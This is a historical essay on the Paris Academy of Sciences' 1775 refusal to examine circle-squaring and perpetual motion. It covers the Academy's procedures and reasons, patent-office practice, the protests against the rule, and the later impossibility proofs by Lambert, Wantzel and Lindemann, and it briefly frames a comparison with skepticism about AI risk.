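# Standing refusals to examine perpetual motion and circle-squaring, and whether AI risk skeptics can cite principles as strong

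## What is a standing refusal, and what did it shut out?

On 3 May 1775, the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris voted to stop receiving or examining papers on squaring the circle. The minutes of that day mention only this problem, but Jacob (2005), in *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l'Académie*, uses the archives to describe a ban that also covered trisecting the angle and perpetual motion.

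A standing refusal is a rule, announced in advance, that a body will not examine any submission of a given kind, whatever its details. Learned societies and patent offices nearly always read each submission and judge it on its own content, because nobody knows what is in a paper before opening it. Squaring the circle and perpetual motion are the famous exceptions. Some people hold that human extinction or a lasting loss of control through artificial intelligence is also too unlikely to deserve serious attention. It is fair to ask whether their grounds are as strong as a physicist's for declining to look at a perpetual motion machine. Making that comparison requires knowing what the learned societies and patent offices actually turned away, and how.

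### Squaring the circle and its two companions

The problem of squaring the circle is more than two thousand years old, as Jacob notes in *De la quadrature du cercle au siècle des Lumières* (2014). The mathematician Jean d'Alembert, writing in the *Encyclopédie* in 1752, defined it as making a square whose surface is "perfectly and geometrically" equal to that of a circle. "Geometrically" means with ruler and compass only. The ruler has no marks and is used to draw a straight line through two existing points. The compass draws a circle around one existing point and through another. The construction has to end after a finite number of these steps. A circle of radius 1 has an area of π, so the side of the matching square is √π. The task is therefore to construct a line exactly √π long with those two tools.

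Squaring the circle requires a square with exactly the circle's area, so a good approximation of π is not enough. Archimedes fitted polygons inside and outside the circle to show that π lies between 3 10/71 and 3 1/7. A much closer fraction, 355/113, is named after Adriaan Metius. Anyone who knows a little geometry can construct a square of area 355/113 with ruler and compass. For a circle one kilometre in radius, the corresponding square would be too large by about a quarter of a square metre. That is accurate enough for surveying, but the two areas are still unequal, and they would remain unequal if the fraction matched π to another decimal place.

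Many of the people who wrote to the Academy missed this point, some crudely and some with real skill. In 1750 Thibault, who signed as "engineer and architect", rolled a cardboard disc along a straight line, measured how far it went, and gave the circumference as 60 for a diameter of 19. That makes π about 3.158, which is outside the limits Archimedes had set. Clerget, whose work the Academy examined the following year, was a far better calculator. He ran two series of approximations from different starting points, stopped when ten digits agreed, and concluded that the result was exact. His fraction, 672,416,761/214,036,900, is right to seven decimals. François Nicole, the academician who reported on it, used a polygon of 24,576 sides drawn around a circle. Its perimeter must be longer than the circle's circumference, but it came out shorter than Clerget's figure for that circumference. Clerget's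 value was therefore too large, by a few hundred-millionths, and the quadrature was false. According to Jacob, Clerget disputed the tables and accused Nicole of being both judge and party.

People usually group squaring the circle with two other construction problems. Trisecting an angle means dividing any given angle into three equal parts with ruler and compass. Some angles, such as a right angle, are easy to trisect, but the problem is to find a method that works for all of them. Doubling the cube means constructing the edge of a cube with twice the volume of a given one, which requires a length of ∛2 times the original edge. Amateurs often attempted all three problems. Papion de Tours, for example, published a *Solution des trois fameux problèmes* in 1782, seven years after the Paris vote. Mathematicians have since proved that all three constructions are impossible, but nobody had done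 so by 1775.

### Perpetual motion, of two kinds

A perpetual motion machine is said to do work for ever without an outside source of energy. "Work" has its physical meaning here, and includes raising water or turning a millstone. Endless movement alone would not qualify. A planet can orbit for billions of years without doing any work of this kind.

Perpetual motion machines of the first kind would put out more energy than they take in. The classic design is the overbalanced wheel, which goes back at least to the Indian mathematician Bhaskara in the twelfth century. Weights on the rim swing outward on one side and fold inward on the other. The designer expects the wheel to keep turning because the outer weights have more leverage, but at any moment fewer weights are on that side, so the two sides balance. A wheel that kept turning while it drove a pump would create energy from nothing, which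 would violate the law of conservation of energy.

Perpetual motion machines of the second kind are harder to fault because they conserve energy. Such a machine would repeatedly take heat from a single body at one temperature and turn all of it into work. One example is a ship that takes in seawater, uses the water's heat to drive its propeller, and drops blocks of ice astern. Its energy would come from the enormous amount of heat in the sea, but it would violate the second law of thermodynamics, under which an engine working in a cycle can turn heat into work only if it passes some of that heat to something colder. The terms "first kind" and "second kind" date from the nineteenth century or later. The academicians of 1775 knew no thermodynamics and treated perpetual motion as a single class.

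Some machines only look like perpetual motion machines. In the 1760s the London jeweller James Cox built a clock that a large mercury barometer kept wound. Changes in air pressure moved the mercury, which lifted the driving weight, so nobody had to wind the clock. The energy came from the atmosphere, and ultimately from the Sun, which heats the air and so keeps the pressure changing. In steady pressure the clock would run down. A rule against "machines that run by themselves" would have excluded Cox's clock even though it worked, a mistake avoided by a rule against machines with no outside source of energy. Anyone drafting a standing refusal therefore has to define what it excludes by what the inventor claims, and somebody has to read far enough to find the claim.

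### What examination normally involved

The Paris Academy, founded in 1666, had a set procedure for papers from outsiders, which Chabot, Passeron and colleagues (2022) reconstruct from its rules and registers in *Introduction générale des éditeurs*. An academician or a minister usually passed the paper to the Academy, which then named commissioners, normally two. One wrote a report and the other countersigned it. The report was read aloud at one of the twice-weekly meetings, and the secretary had it copied into the minutes. The outcome could be approval with a recommendation to print, a few words of encouragement, or rejection. Under the rules of 1699, academicians were also responsible for certifying that machines were new and useful. This certification conferred no monopoly, and inventors who wanted the exclusive right to exploit a machine applied mainly to the Bureau of Commerce.

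A quarter of the commissions named in 1744 never reported, and by 1774 the share was just over half. Chabot and colleagues suspect that as submissions increased, academicians saved their effort for work that seemed worth it. D'Alembert's reports give an idea of what the Academy received. He took part in 143, of which 91 dealt with people who were neither members nor official correspondents of the Academy. Thirty of those 91 were negative, including 16 on quadratures and related problems and seven on projects for machines.

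The Academy also had an older rule that looks a little like a standing refusal. From 1714 it declined, with some exceptions, to examine outsiders' works that were already in print, on the ground that the public had pre-empted its judgement. But an author could avoid that rule by sending a manuscript, whereas after 1775 the Academy refused to examine quadratures of the circle in any form.

A patent examiner has a different job, because a patent is a bargain. The inventor can exclude others from making or selling the invention for a number of years, and in exchange tells the public how it works. Four requirements matter for perpetual motion. Novelty means that nobody has already made or described the invention. Utility means that it has a real use. Operability, which American examiners treat as part of utility, means that it can do what the application claims. Enablement, the inventor's side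 of the bargain, means that the application describes the invention well enough for a person skilled in the field to make and use it. According to the USPTO's *608 Disclosure* (2013), a section of the United States Patent and Trademark Office's manual for examiners, requiring adequate disclosure ensures that "the public receives something in return" for the rights it gives up.

A perpetual motion machine can meet the patent requirement of novelty, but it fails on operability because it does not work. It also fails on enablement, because no description can teach a reader to make a working version, even if the inventor has drawn every gear. Circle-squarers cannot apply for a patent on their results, because a result in pure mathematics is not a patentable invention. Only the learned societies could judge their work, so a society's refusal to examine it was more serious for them than for someone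 with a machine, who could also apply for a patent.

### Four ways of turning a claim away

Institutions differed in how they "banned" circle-squaring and perpetual motion. There were at least four practices, and they left the submitter in quite different positions.

A body can refuse to receive a paper at all. The Academy in Paris said it "would neither receive nor examine" any memoir on the quadrature. This proved hard to carry out to the letter, as someone evidently took in and filed two quadratures that are in the Academy's files. One, from April 1779, is by Christophe Doniat, a former soldier turned surveyor who also asked for money to buy clothes. The other, from 1785, is by Pierre Lanous, who had heard that there was a prize.

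An academy can also receive a paper and leave it unread. The academy at Lyon came close to this in 1783. Citing the Paris example, its members resolved to give no further judgement on quadratures and to keep "the most absolute silence" about any that arrived. In Paris, academicians had sometimes done the same without announcing it. When a naval clerk named Mazières du Buast wrote in 1752 that he had squared the circle, they neither produced a report nor mentioned his claim in the minutes. Unannounced neglect is not a standing refusal, and it is arguably worse for the person waiting, who cannot tell a rejection from a delay. It also breeds suspicion. Vausenville, an embittered circle-squarer who tried to take the Academy to court, alleged that it kept a special commissioner who judged papers on proscribed subjects without reading them. Jacob finds this more than implausible, since Edme-Sébastien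 Jeaurat, the astronomer who handled most of the quadratures in the years before the ban, was conscientious about them.

An academy can properly leave a paper unread if both sides understand the arrangement. Authors who wanted proof of priority could leave a sealed packet with the Academy, marked on the outside with a name and a date. The Academy vouched for the date but not for the contents. The secretary began numbering the packets in 1735 and had reached 288 when the Academy closed in 1793. D'Alembert deposited several.

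Rejection on theoretical grounds differs from a standing refusal because an official reads the submission. British patent examiners treat a device that clearly contradicts well-established physical laws as having no industrial application, which is roughly the British counterpart of utility. American examiners can reject it as inoperative. In both countries the applicant may file, learns the reason for the rejection, and can argue against it. Nicole's polygon tables gave the Paris academicians a similar shortcut in mathematics. A commissioner still had to check the proposed value of π against the tables, but if it fell outside the possible limits, the commissioner could dismiss the paper without following its argument.

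The last practice is to ask for a demonstration before going further. Under the USPTO's *608.03 Models, Exhibits, Specimens* (2012), American examiners do not ordinarily require a model to show that a device works, "with the exception of cases involving perpetual motion". The USPTO's guidance for applicants, *Models, exhibits and specimens*, is looser. It says the office "may" request a working model in such cases, which is a device that shows the invention doing what its inventor claims. This request shifts the work to the inventor and leaves open, at least formally, the possibility that the device works. Examiners of circle-squaring claims have no equivalent request to make, because a drawing, however fine, cannot show that two areas are exactly equal. The inventor would have to supply a proof, which someone would then have to read.

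Only the votes in Paris and Lyon were standing refusals in the strict sense, and they may not have had many formal imitators. Jacob found no similar decision in the *Philosophical Transactions* of the Royal Society in London or in the memoirs of the Berlin academy, but thinks the ban took hold across Europe anyway because scholars everywhere already agreed that the problem had no solution. Patent offices don't go as far as the Paris academy did, since they read the applications they receive. But an examiner who rejects a machine as contrary to physics has still judged it without seeing it run, confident that a demonstration would be a waste of time. The academicians felt the same about reading another quadrature, although no one could yet prove them right.

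## What did the Paris Academy decide in 1775, and why?

Louis Dufé de la Frainaye, a valet to the duc d'Orléans, submitted the quadrature that prompted the vote. He had sent the Academy an earlier one in 1772 and received a severe report. He published his demonstration in 1774, and the next year he sent the Academy a memoir that made π equal to 256/81, about 3.1605. He relied, according to Jacob, on his own definition of the square root of a quantity as one eighth of it. A reader could tell that the answer was wrong without following the argument, because 3.1605 is well above the upper limit that Archimedes had proved for π.

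### Two versions of the rule

On 3 May 1775 the members used La Frainaye's memoir to ask whether they should go on receiving papers on its subject and "some other similar ones", which took up a good deal of time and produced nothing. They voted, but the answer the secretary recorded covers only the quadrature of the circle.

The Academy published a broader rule, with its reasons, in the *Histoire* part of its annual volume for 1775. The mathematician Ernest William Hobson summarised this text in English and attributed it to Condorcet, the Academy's secretary. According to Hobson, the resolution applied to perpetual motion machines as well as three geometrical problems, which were doubling the cube, trisecting the angle and squaring the circle. Demours, the Academy's indexer, put the three problems under the resolution in *Table générale des matières* (1786), but gave the "impossibility" of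 constructing a perpetual motion a separate reference, four pages further on.

Condorcet may have widened the rule when he wrote it up, or the secretary's minute may record only the part of the vote that La Frainaye's paper had made urgent. Either way, the Academy published the broad version as its own.

The Academy argued from mechanics in its printed case against perpetual motion. It reasoned that a force can produce only an effect equal to its cause, so a finite push cannot do work for ever, even in a machine without friction. A body could keep moving for ever only if it acted on nothing else, which would make it useless to the inventor. The Academy added that the search was expensive, had ruined families, and had used up the talents of mechanics who might have done valuable work. For the quadrature, it relied much more on its experience of the people who sent it papers.

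### Ninety years of circle-squarers

In its first years the Academy rarely dealt with such people. Bertrand, in *L'Académie des sciences et les académiciens de 1666 à 1793* (1869), describes a company of sixteen that filled its meetings with its own work. Once or twice a year at most, an inventor with a powerful patron presented a way of desalting seawater, a new method for finding longitude, or a scheme "to produce force without consuming any".

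Circle-squarers began submitting work to the Academy in large numbers from about 1740. Between 1686 and 1775 the Academy received more than 300 memoirs on the quadrature, and Jacob identified about 150 authors. Most people who worked on the problem in the seventeenth century had been scholars, but the newcomers included priests, army officers, lawyers and a former hospital bursar. In 1740 the Jesuit Louis-Bertrand Castel described them as "half-geometers" who hardly knew their Euclid and thought that wit, hard work or even luck could replace learning.

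Three hundred memoirs in ninety years is only three or four a year, which seems few for a body that met twice a week. Jacob's list of the reports has no more than nine in any year, and most of those were a page or less. But some authors took more work than the average suggests, either because they were good enough to be hard to refute or because they kept coming back.

Robert Basselin, a professor of philosophy at the University of Paris, published a quadrature in 1735 that gave π as about 3.1416, within Archimedes' limits. According to Jacob, Alexis Clairaut, one of the ablest mathematicians in France, was given the job of finding the mistake. Clairaut first reported that Basselin's private vocabulary made the solution extremely hard to describe. After "a great number of conferences" with Basselin, he found the error. Basselin had taken four areas to be in arithmetic progression, meaning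 that each exceeded the one before by the same amount, when only three of them were. The Academy sent Basselin a copy of the report, but he would not accept it. The *Mémoires de Trévoux*, a learned journal, then published a twenty-page analysis by another critic, and Basselin answered in 1742 with a new manuscript. By then the academicians had spent some six years on a single wrong answer from a man they wanted to treat with respect, and they did not comment on the new manuscript.

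### What the Academy tried first

Some academicians took the trouble to show authors where they had gone wrong. In 1767 Alexandre Pingré wrote a fair and clear four-page refutation of a quadrature by a man named Chimoni. Chimoni had imagined laying an arc as long as the original circle's circumference on larger and larger circles, doubling the radius at each step, so that the arc grew flatter and finally became a straight line. This led him to a formula connecting a circle's diameter with the length of an arc. Pingré tried it on arcs of different sizes, for a circle of diameter 1. An arc of 90 degrees gave a circumference of 3.1463, one of 60 degrees gave 3.1425, and one of 36 degrees gave 3.1417. An exact formula would have given the same number every time. Chimoni had mistaken a decent approximation, which improved as the arc got smaller, for an equality.

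Explaining the problem clearly to circle-squarers did not always help. In the winter of 1753–54 a Rennes lawyer named Seguin sent two quadratures to the astronomer Cassini, who explained that the task was to find two numbers exactly in the ratio of the diameter to the circumference. Seguin thanked him and admitted that his attempts had been the ideas of a man who did not understand the question. Then he sent another quadrature. When that met with doubts, he argued that either his ratio was right or nobody would ever find two such numbers. Nobody ever will, because π is irrational, but Seguin meant the argument as a defence of his ratio. In July 1754 the academician Jean-Baptiste Leroy closed the matter by pointing out that Seguin had treated the division of the circle into 360 degrees as a fact about circles, when it is only a convention.

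François Nicole tried to reduce the work of checking proposed solutions. He had first calculated a series of polygons in 1727 to answer a Lyon physician, and by 1751 he had produced much fuller tables, which commissioners came to rely on. That May, he and a colleague used them to check a certain Clavius's claim that the ratio of diameter to circumference was 22 to 69, which makes π about 3.136. Nicole's table included a polygon inside the circle with a perimeter of 3.139 times the diameter. The circumference must be longer than that perimeter, so Clavius's value was too low.

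Nicole hoped that circle-squarers would use the tables to check their work before sending it in. But the tables can only show that an answer is wrong, not which step is faulty, and someone who is sure of every step will suspect the tables. Clerget, the skilled calculator whose value failed in the eighth decimal, did so, objecting that Nicole had dropped the remainders when extracting square roots, so that the polygon supposedly outside the circle was slightly too small and cut into it. The concern was sensible, and Nicole had calculated to sixteen significant figures because he shared it. Clerget still published 65 pages of new calculations and replies to his critics, who by then included academicians in Berlin and Montpellier as well as Paris.

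The next remedy was Jean-Étienne Montucla's 1754 history of research on the quadrature. One of its declared aims was to stem the flow of false solutions. Montucla blamed ignorance, and suggested that the academies might oblige circle-squarers to learn the established results first. But he wrote for people who already knew the new calculus. Fewer memoirs reached the Academy between 1756 and 1760, though Jacob attributes the drop mostly to the Seven Years' War and food shortages. Some readers took the book as further evidence against the academicians. Papion de Tours believed that a member of the Paris Academy had written it to keep geometers away from the problem, but Montucla belonged to the academy at Lyon.

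Meanwhile the Academy was quietly giving less attention to each paper. From 1745 it usually appointed only one commissioner to examine a quadrature, although most of its commissions in that century had two or more. Quadratures also made up a third of the memoirs that it "forgot" in 1754. In February 1775 a royal notary named Dumont, who had received no answer, wrote to Condorcet that a body founded to advance the sciences had to acknowledge what people sent it, and hinted that he could complain to a magistrate.

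The closest precedent for the 1775 vote came on 1 September 1745, when the Academy refused to examine any more memoirs from a cleric named Ancelot. He had sent ten since 1742, all with the same mistake in slightly different forms. The Academy based that refusal on Ancelot's own work, whereas the 1775 vote, prompted by La Frainaye's memoir, applied to people whose work it had never seen.

### D'Alembert and Jeaurat

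Most of the reports on Ancelot fell to Jean d'Alembert, then in his twenties, who wrote six negative ones, several of them with Clairaut. Jacob thinks the experience convinced him that the work was useless. In January 1746 d'Alembert rejected another quadrature by writing on the manuscript that it was worth nothing. In 1750 he took 87 days to write four lines on a paper by a monk named Barthélemy, when commissioners took about ten days on average. Barthélemy had assumed the equality of areas that he was supposed to prove, but d'Alembert mentioned only "vague and faulty principles".

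Jacob says d'Alembert originated the ban, and hostile contemporaries also blamed him for it. She reconstructs his reasons mainly from how he treated the papers. He thought circle-squarers were beyond correction and the Academy should spend its time on work that might produce results.

Edme-Sébastien Jeaurat, by contrast, was patient with circle-squarers. He had been a mapmaking engineer and had taught mathematics at the military school before joining the Academy as an assistant astronomer in 1763. He began examining quadratures in 1764, and in 1768 he wrote all nine of the reports that Jacob lists. When Cothenet, the former hospital bursar, tried to square the circle with two toothed wheels rolling on each other, Jeaurat described the mechanism and explained that it could not work because a mechanical device gives only a mechanical measurement, never an exact one. Cothenet tried again the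 following year, and Jeaurat wrote two and a half pages in response. In 1771 he advised an author named Mariot to learn the state of the question before writing again.

Neither Jeaurat nor d'Alembert expected to find a true quadrature among the submissions, but they disagreed about whether the Academy owed the authors an explanation. Jeaurat saw a report as a lesson, worth writing even when the paper had no merit, while d'Alembert thought a report that changed nobody's mind wasted an academician's time.

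Jacob believes that Jeaurat's willingness to examine circle-squarers' work delayed the ban, which could otherwise have come around 1750. In 1775 Jeaurat took over the *Connaissance des temps*, the annual volume of astronomical data, and had much less time for circle-squarers. This explanation seems right but incomplete, because Jacob's own list shows that the work had begun to shift to others earlier. Jeaurat wrote only one of the eleven reports from 1772 to 1774. Colleagues wrote the other ten, among them Bailly, Cousin, Vandermonde and the young Pierre-Simon Laplace, who wrote one. Several of the Academy's best mathematicians had therefore done this work recently when the Academy voted.

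### The four printed reasons

The Academy's first reason was mathematical. It said that James Gregory and Isaac Newton had given different proofs that the "indefinite" quadrature, a general rule for the area of any sector (slice) of a circle, was impossible. The historian Jesper Lützen analyses these arguments, along with those of Wallis and Leibniz, in *17th century arguments for the impossibility of the indefinite and the definite circle quadrature*. For sectors, the arguments address whether an algebraic expression can give the area in terms of the radius and the chord, the straight line joining the ends of the arc.

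Circle-squarers needed only the area of the whole circle, and a special case can be solvable even when the general problem is not. A right angle, for example, can be trisected with compass and straightedge, although no such method works for every angle. The Academy thought it likely that what held for sectors in general also held for the whole circle. Mathematicians proved that conclusion a century later, but in 1775 it was a well-informed guess.

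The second reason was that more than seventy years of experience had convinced the Academy that refuting false quadratures was useless, because circle-squarers would not give them up. Basselin, Seguin and Clerget all fit this pattern, as does Jean Honoré Maure, who had been pestering the Academy for fifteen years. This is the strongest of the four reasons, and the academicians could support it from their own files.

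The files may make these authors look more stubborn as a group than they were, though. An author who accepted a report had no reason to write again, so most of the paper came from those who didn't. Most of the names in Jacob's list of reports appear only once. Some of those people may have understood the explanation, and others may just have given up. The academicians couldn't tell which, and examiners such as Pingré and Jeaurat may have done more good than anyone knew.

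The Academy's third reason was that it wanted to end a rumour that governments had promised large rewards for squaring the circle. Only about a tenth of the authors asked for money, but such requests went back decades. In one version of the rumour, the emperor Charles V had promised 100,000 écus, but Jacob found no basis for this. Another version was more troublesome because it concerned a real prize.

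Jean-Baptiste Rouillé de Meslay, a rich magistrate who died in 1715, left the Academy two annuities to fund two prizes. The larger, of 4,000 livres a year, was for essays on what holds the planets up and moves them, and on the principles of light and motion. The smaller, of 1,000 livres, was for better ways of finding longitude at sea and other discoveries useful to navigation. His son contested the will, calling the proposed research fanciful, exhausted or useless, but a court upheld the legacy in September 1717. Two months later the *Nouvelles littéraires*, a sensationalist gazette, reported that Rouillé de Meslay had left a million livres for longitude and a further 10,000 for a certain scholar, on condition that he worked on squaring the circle.

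By May 1718, a man named Gherardini had made the first claim to the prize, on the ground that the true quadrature contained "perfect knowledge of longitudes". A square exactly equal in area to a circle does not help find a ship's position. But circle-squarers who believed it did could hope for the prize money, and the idea spread among them through open letters and pamphlets. Hullon, a former army cadet, proposed that the Academy make the quadrature the subject of its navigation prize, so that he could win it in keeping with the founder's wishes. The secretary replied that the prize subject was already set for three years.

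The Academy was right that the rumour existed and was false, but this is a rather weak reason for a ban. The Academy could have announced that there was no prize and gone on reading the papers. Refusing to read them did not end the rumour either, as Pierre Lanous's hopeful letter of 1785 showed.

The Academy's last reason was humanity. It wrote that circle-squarers' obsession disturbed the order of society and that these popular opinions had been "fatal to several families". It therefore saw a duty to destroy these beliefs by a public declaration. Jacob found that fewer than ten of about 150 authors became unreasonable in defending their work. One of them, Father Lemuet of Metz, argued his case in the journals for twenty years, but the worst disturbance she can attribute to him was a debate about the quadrature with a brother in his own religious house.

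A few did come to real harm. The chevalier de Causans, a colonel of infantry, produced about thirty pamphlets, letters and prospectuses between 1753 and 1760 and raised a subscription to publish his theories. The king had to intervene to save him from the courts and from ruin. Jacques Mathulon, the Lyon physician whom Nicole had answered in 1727, lost a good part of his fortune. He had earlier published designs for fire engines that he called "perpetual motion", so his work fell into both of the classes that the Academy later refused to examine.

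Mathulon had deposited a large sum with a notary for anyone who could show that his quadrature was wrong. According to Jacob, the refutation had to appear in the *Journal des sçavans* with the Academy's approval, and Mathulon would get his money back if nobody produced one within three months. Nicole replied in time, showing only that Mathulon's two different quadratures could not both be right, and gave up his winnings to the Lyon hospital. Mathulon disputed the payment until a court awarded 1,000 écus to the poor. If the academicians had ignored him, he would have kept his money, so silence would have been kinder to him than examination.

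Jacob sees a fifth reason behind the other four, one the Academy was reluctant to state plainly. Nearly every scholar of the time was certain that the problem had no solution. In its volume for 1701, the Academy had remarked that geometers would long ago have declared the quadrature impossible "with one voice" if they were willing to pronounce without absolute proof. Yet the Academy went on examining quadratures for another seventy-four years, so certainty alone can't explain why the vote came when it did. By 1775 the Academy had more work of every kind, Jeaurat was less available, and a few of the authors had become openly hostile.

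### The protests

Vausenville, once the Academy's correspondent in Rouen, was the most hostile. He had invented a machine for printing music paper and moved to Paris to exploit his royal privilege for it. Under the rules, he lost his title of correspondent when he moved, and he took this as an insult. In June 1779 he served a summons on d'Alembert, Jeaurat and Cousin and demanded 150,000 livres, which he said Rouillé de Meslay had left for squaring the circle.

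The astronomer Lalande replied in the *Journal de Paris* that he had the printed will in his hands and that it did not mention the quadrature. Vausenville called the ban "an act of despotism", but it had nothing to do with his grievance. Jeaurat and Cousin had examined the memoir he was suing over and reported on 21 January 1775, more than three months before the vote, that its fundamental proposition was false. His lawsuit seems to have gone no further than its opening stage. Jacob found a final judgment in only one quadrature dispute, Mathulon's.

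Simon Linguet made the better argument. He was a disbarred lawyer turned journalist who had lost the editorship of one journal after attacking the Academy, so he was hardly neutral. In 1779 he admitted that his "old geometry" was not good enough to judge Vausenville's solution, but he objected to the Academy's procedure. He wrote that a scientific academy that refused to look at quadratures was like a synod that resolved to stop answering its own clergy's difficulties, and that no other academy had tried to escape this duty. He considered the decision a denial of justice and suspected that the Academy was hiding its wish to keep the Rouillé de Meslay money.

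The suspicion about the money was baseless, but the complaint about duty had some basis, because the Academy had accepted the duty itself. The astronomer Jean-Sylvain Bailly wrote in a report of 1769 that it was certain "the Academy must listen to everyone", but added that if circle-squarers could reopen a judgment and obtain new commissioners, every member would have to serve before they were convinced. This argument about appeals justifies refusing to hear the same person repeatedly, as the Academy had done with Ancelot. Linguet was asking about people who had never been heard, and the Academy could reply only that it already knew what their papers would be worth.

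Jacob knows of no scholar in Europe who objected to the Academy's decision. The opposition came from circle-squarers and a journalist with a grudge, so it was easy to dismiss.

### How the Academy applied its rule

The ban reduced the Academy's work. Jacob's list of reports has only three entries after May 1775, though the Academy stayed open until 1793. One is a three-line note from November 1775 in which the secretary told a claimant named Filkin that there was no reward. Another records Vausenville's summons.

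The third is an actual examination. In May 1777 Cousin reported on a memoir by Villarmois. Read literally, the resolution excluded any memoir on the quadrature, including this one. But Villarmois had called his paper "On the impossibility of the quadrature of the circle", and Jacob supposes that the academicians hoped for a real proof of this. Instead, the paper presented a theory in which points are perfectly round, indivisible bodies. Cousin found it sad to have to report such "extravagances" to the Academy. Still, the exception was sensible, because a proof of impossibility would have given the ban the foundation it lacked.

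The Lyon academy copied the rule in August 1783 for a more delicate purpose. A member, the abbé Roux, had just read a printed quadrature by Father Balleur, an Oratorian priest, and considered it a "delirium". His colleagues did not want to wound Balleur's pride by telling him that his work had been examined and had failed, so they decided to write to him about the new rule instead.

The Berlin academicians also received attempts to square the circle, most of them in spring according to Lalande, who had spent a year there. Jacob found no similar vote in Berlin, so receiving many bad papers evidently did not force an academy to announce that it would stop reading them.

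The rule on perpetual motion outlasted the institution that made it. Scientific American's *Perpetual Motion* (1852) reports that the American consul, Goodrich, wrote to the French Academy of Sciences on behalf of a fellow citizen who had heard of a prize for discovering perpetual motion. The members unanimously ordered a reply telling him that the Academy had offered no such prize and had a rule against considering any communication on the subject. The magazine added that many Americans believed the Academy and the Royal Society had standing offers of large prizes for both perpetual motion and squaring the circle.

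## How strong was the theory behind the ban, then and now?

When the Academy voted in 1775, nobody had proved that squaring the circle is impossible or shown that every conceivable perpetual motion machine must fail. Mathematicians completed the proof about the circle in 1882. Physicists worked out in the 1840s and 1850s why machines that use heat cannot escape the rules that govern weights and levers, but their case against perpetual motion still rests on evidence rather than proof.

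### From likelihood to proof

In 1775 the Academy still had only the strong likelihood it had acknowledged in 1701. Jacob finds only one recent theoretical result that could have supported the vote, Johann Heinrich Lambert's proof that π is irrational (not equal to any fraction of two whole numbers). According to Roegel in *The irrationality of π*, Lambert found the proof in the 1760s and published it in 1768, but Jacob says it attracted little notice at the time.

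Lambert began by writing the tangent of an angle x as a continued fraction, in which each denominator contains a further fraction:

tan x = x / (1 − x² / (3 − x² / (5 − …)))

He used it to show that if x is a fraction other than zero, tan x is irrational. The tangent of π/4, or 45 degrees, is 1, which is rational. So π/4 cannot be a fraction, and neither can π.

This refuted many circle-squarers, including La Frainaye, who gave π as 256/81, and Clerget, who gave it as a fraction with a nine-digit numerator. From 1768 the academicians could have cited a theorem to reject any memoir that gave π as a fraction, but in their printed case they relied on Gregory and Newton.

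But the irrationality of π does not rule out squaring the circle. The square root of 2 is also irrational, and anyone can construct it by drawing the diagonal of a square with sides of length 1. In 1685 the Polish Jesuit Adam Kochański published a simple ruler-and-compass construction that approximates π with a line of length √(40/3 − 2√3), or about 3.14153. If someone had claimed that this length was exactly π, Lambert's theorem would not have refuted the claim, because the number is irrational too. The academicians would have had to compare decimals, and more of them for a closer approximation.

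To rule out all such constructions, mathematicians needed to know which lengths a ruler and compass can produce. Finding where two lines meet takes a linear equation, and finding where a circle meets a line or another circle takes at most a quadratic one, so each step adds at most one new square root to the numbers already available. *A Hierarchy of Geometric Constructions* (2025) describes the result as a tower of extensions, each obtained by adjoining a square root. Pierre Wantzel, a 23-year-old engineering student in Paris, published the decisive version of this analysis in 1837. He showed that a constructible length must satisfy an equation with rational coefficients whose degree, once the equation is reduced as far as possible, is a power of 2. Doubling the cube requires a solution of x³ = 2, which has degree 3 and cannot be reduced, so the construction is impossible. Trisecting a 120-degree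 angle leads to another irreducible cubic.

The Academy had part of this argument in 1775. *Why was Wantzel overlooked for a century?* (Lützen, 2009) describes how Montucla claimed in 1754 to prove that doubling the cube and trisecting the angle were impossible. He reasoned that a cubic equation has three roots, but circles and straight lines meet in at most two points. He assumed without proof that the cubics could not be reduced. He also became convinced that Gregory had proved the quadrature impossible, though he later admitted that the proof was generally considered unconvincing.

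Wantzel's analysis showed what remained to be proved to settle the quadrature. A number is algebraic if it solves some polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, and transcendental otherwise. All constructible lengths are algebraic, because repeated squaring removes the square roots. Kochański's length, for example, satisfies 9x⁴ − 240x² + 1492 = 0. So if π is transcendental, nobody can square the circle.

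Ferdinand Lindemann proved in 1882, 107 years after the ban, that squaring the circle is impossible. In the opening of his paper, translated in Milla (2020), *The Transcendence of π and the Squaring of the Circle*, Lindemann wrote that people generally considered the quadrature impossible because so many attempts had failed, but that so far there had been "no evidence of this impossibility".

Milla also gives the simpler proof that David Hilbert published in 1893. Suppose π is algebraic. Then iπ is algebraic too, where i is the square root of −1, so it is one of the roots x₁, x₂, …, xₘ of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients. Leonhard Euler had discovered that e^(iπ) = −1, where e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. One factor of (1 + e^x₁)(1 + e^x₂)…(1 + e^xₘ) is therefore zero, so the whole product is zero. Multiplying it out gives 1 plus a sum of powers of e whose exponents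 are all the roots of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients. Hilbert showed that 1 plus such a sum can never be zero. He multiplied the expression by a suitable integral and divided by a factorial, which split it into a nonzero whole number and a remainder smaller than 1. These cannot add up to zero, so π is not algebraic.

If a ruler and compass could produce √π, then √π would be algebraic, and so would its square, π. The proof applies to every construction with those tools, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

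Lindemann's theorem rules out squaring the circle with straightedge and compass, but not with other tools. Lützen (2011) explains in *Mathematical Impossibility in History and in the Classroom* that when mathematicians call a problem impossible, amateurs often think they mean it has no solution at all, rather than none by a particular, strictly defined method. One can trisect any angle with a ruler that has two marks on it, and Archimedes squared the circle with a spiral. A refusal based on Lindemann's theorem therefore has to specify the permitted tools, or it will exclude correct work.

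### Perpetual motion as a premise

Scientists used the impossibility of perpetual motion to discover other laws long before they could justify it. Jenkins (2013), in *The mechanical career of Councillor Orffyreus, confidence man*, traces this use to Simon Stevin, a Flemish engineer of the late sixteenth century. Stevin imagined a loop of fourteen equal balls draped over a triangular block with one slope twice as long as the other. Four balls lie on the long slope, two lie on the short one, and the other eight hang below in a symmetrical curve. If the four did not balance the two, the loop would begin to slide. But once every ball had moved one place, the arrangement would be the same as before, so the loop would slide forever. Stevin considered this absurd and concluded that the four balls balance the two. It follows, correctly, that a weight pulls half as hard on a slope twice as long.

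Christiaan Huygens built his theory of the pendulum in 1673 on a similar assumption, that weights moving under gravity alone cannot raise their common centre of gravity. He had also found that when perfectly elastic bodies collide, the total of mass times speed squared stays the same. From 1686 Gottfried Leibniz argued that nature conserved this quantity, which he called *vis viva* or "living force". The followers of René Descartes held that nature conserved mass times speed instead. One of Leibniz's arguments against them was that their view would make perpetual motion possible.

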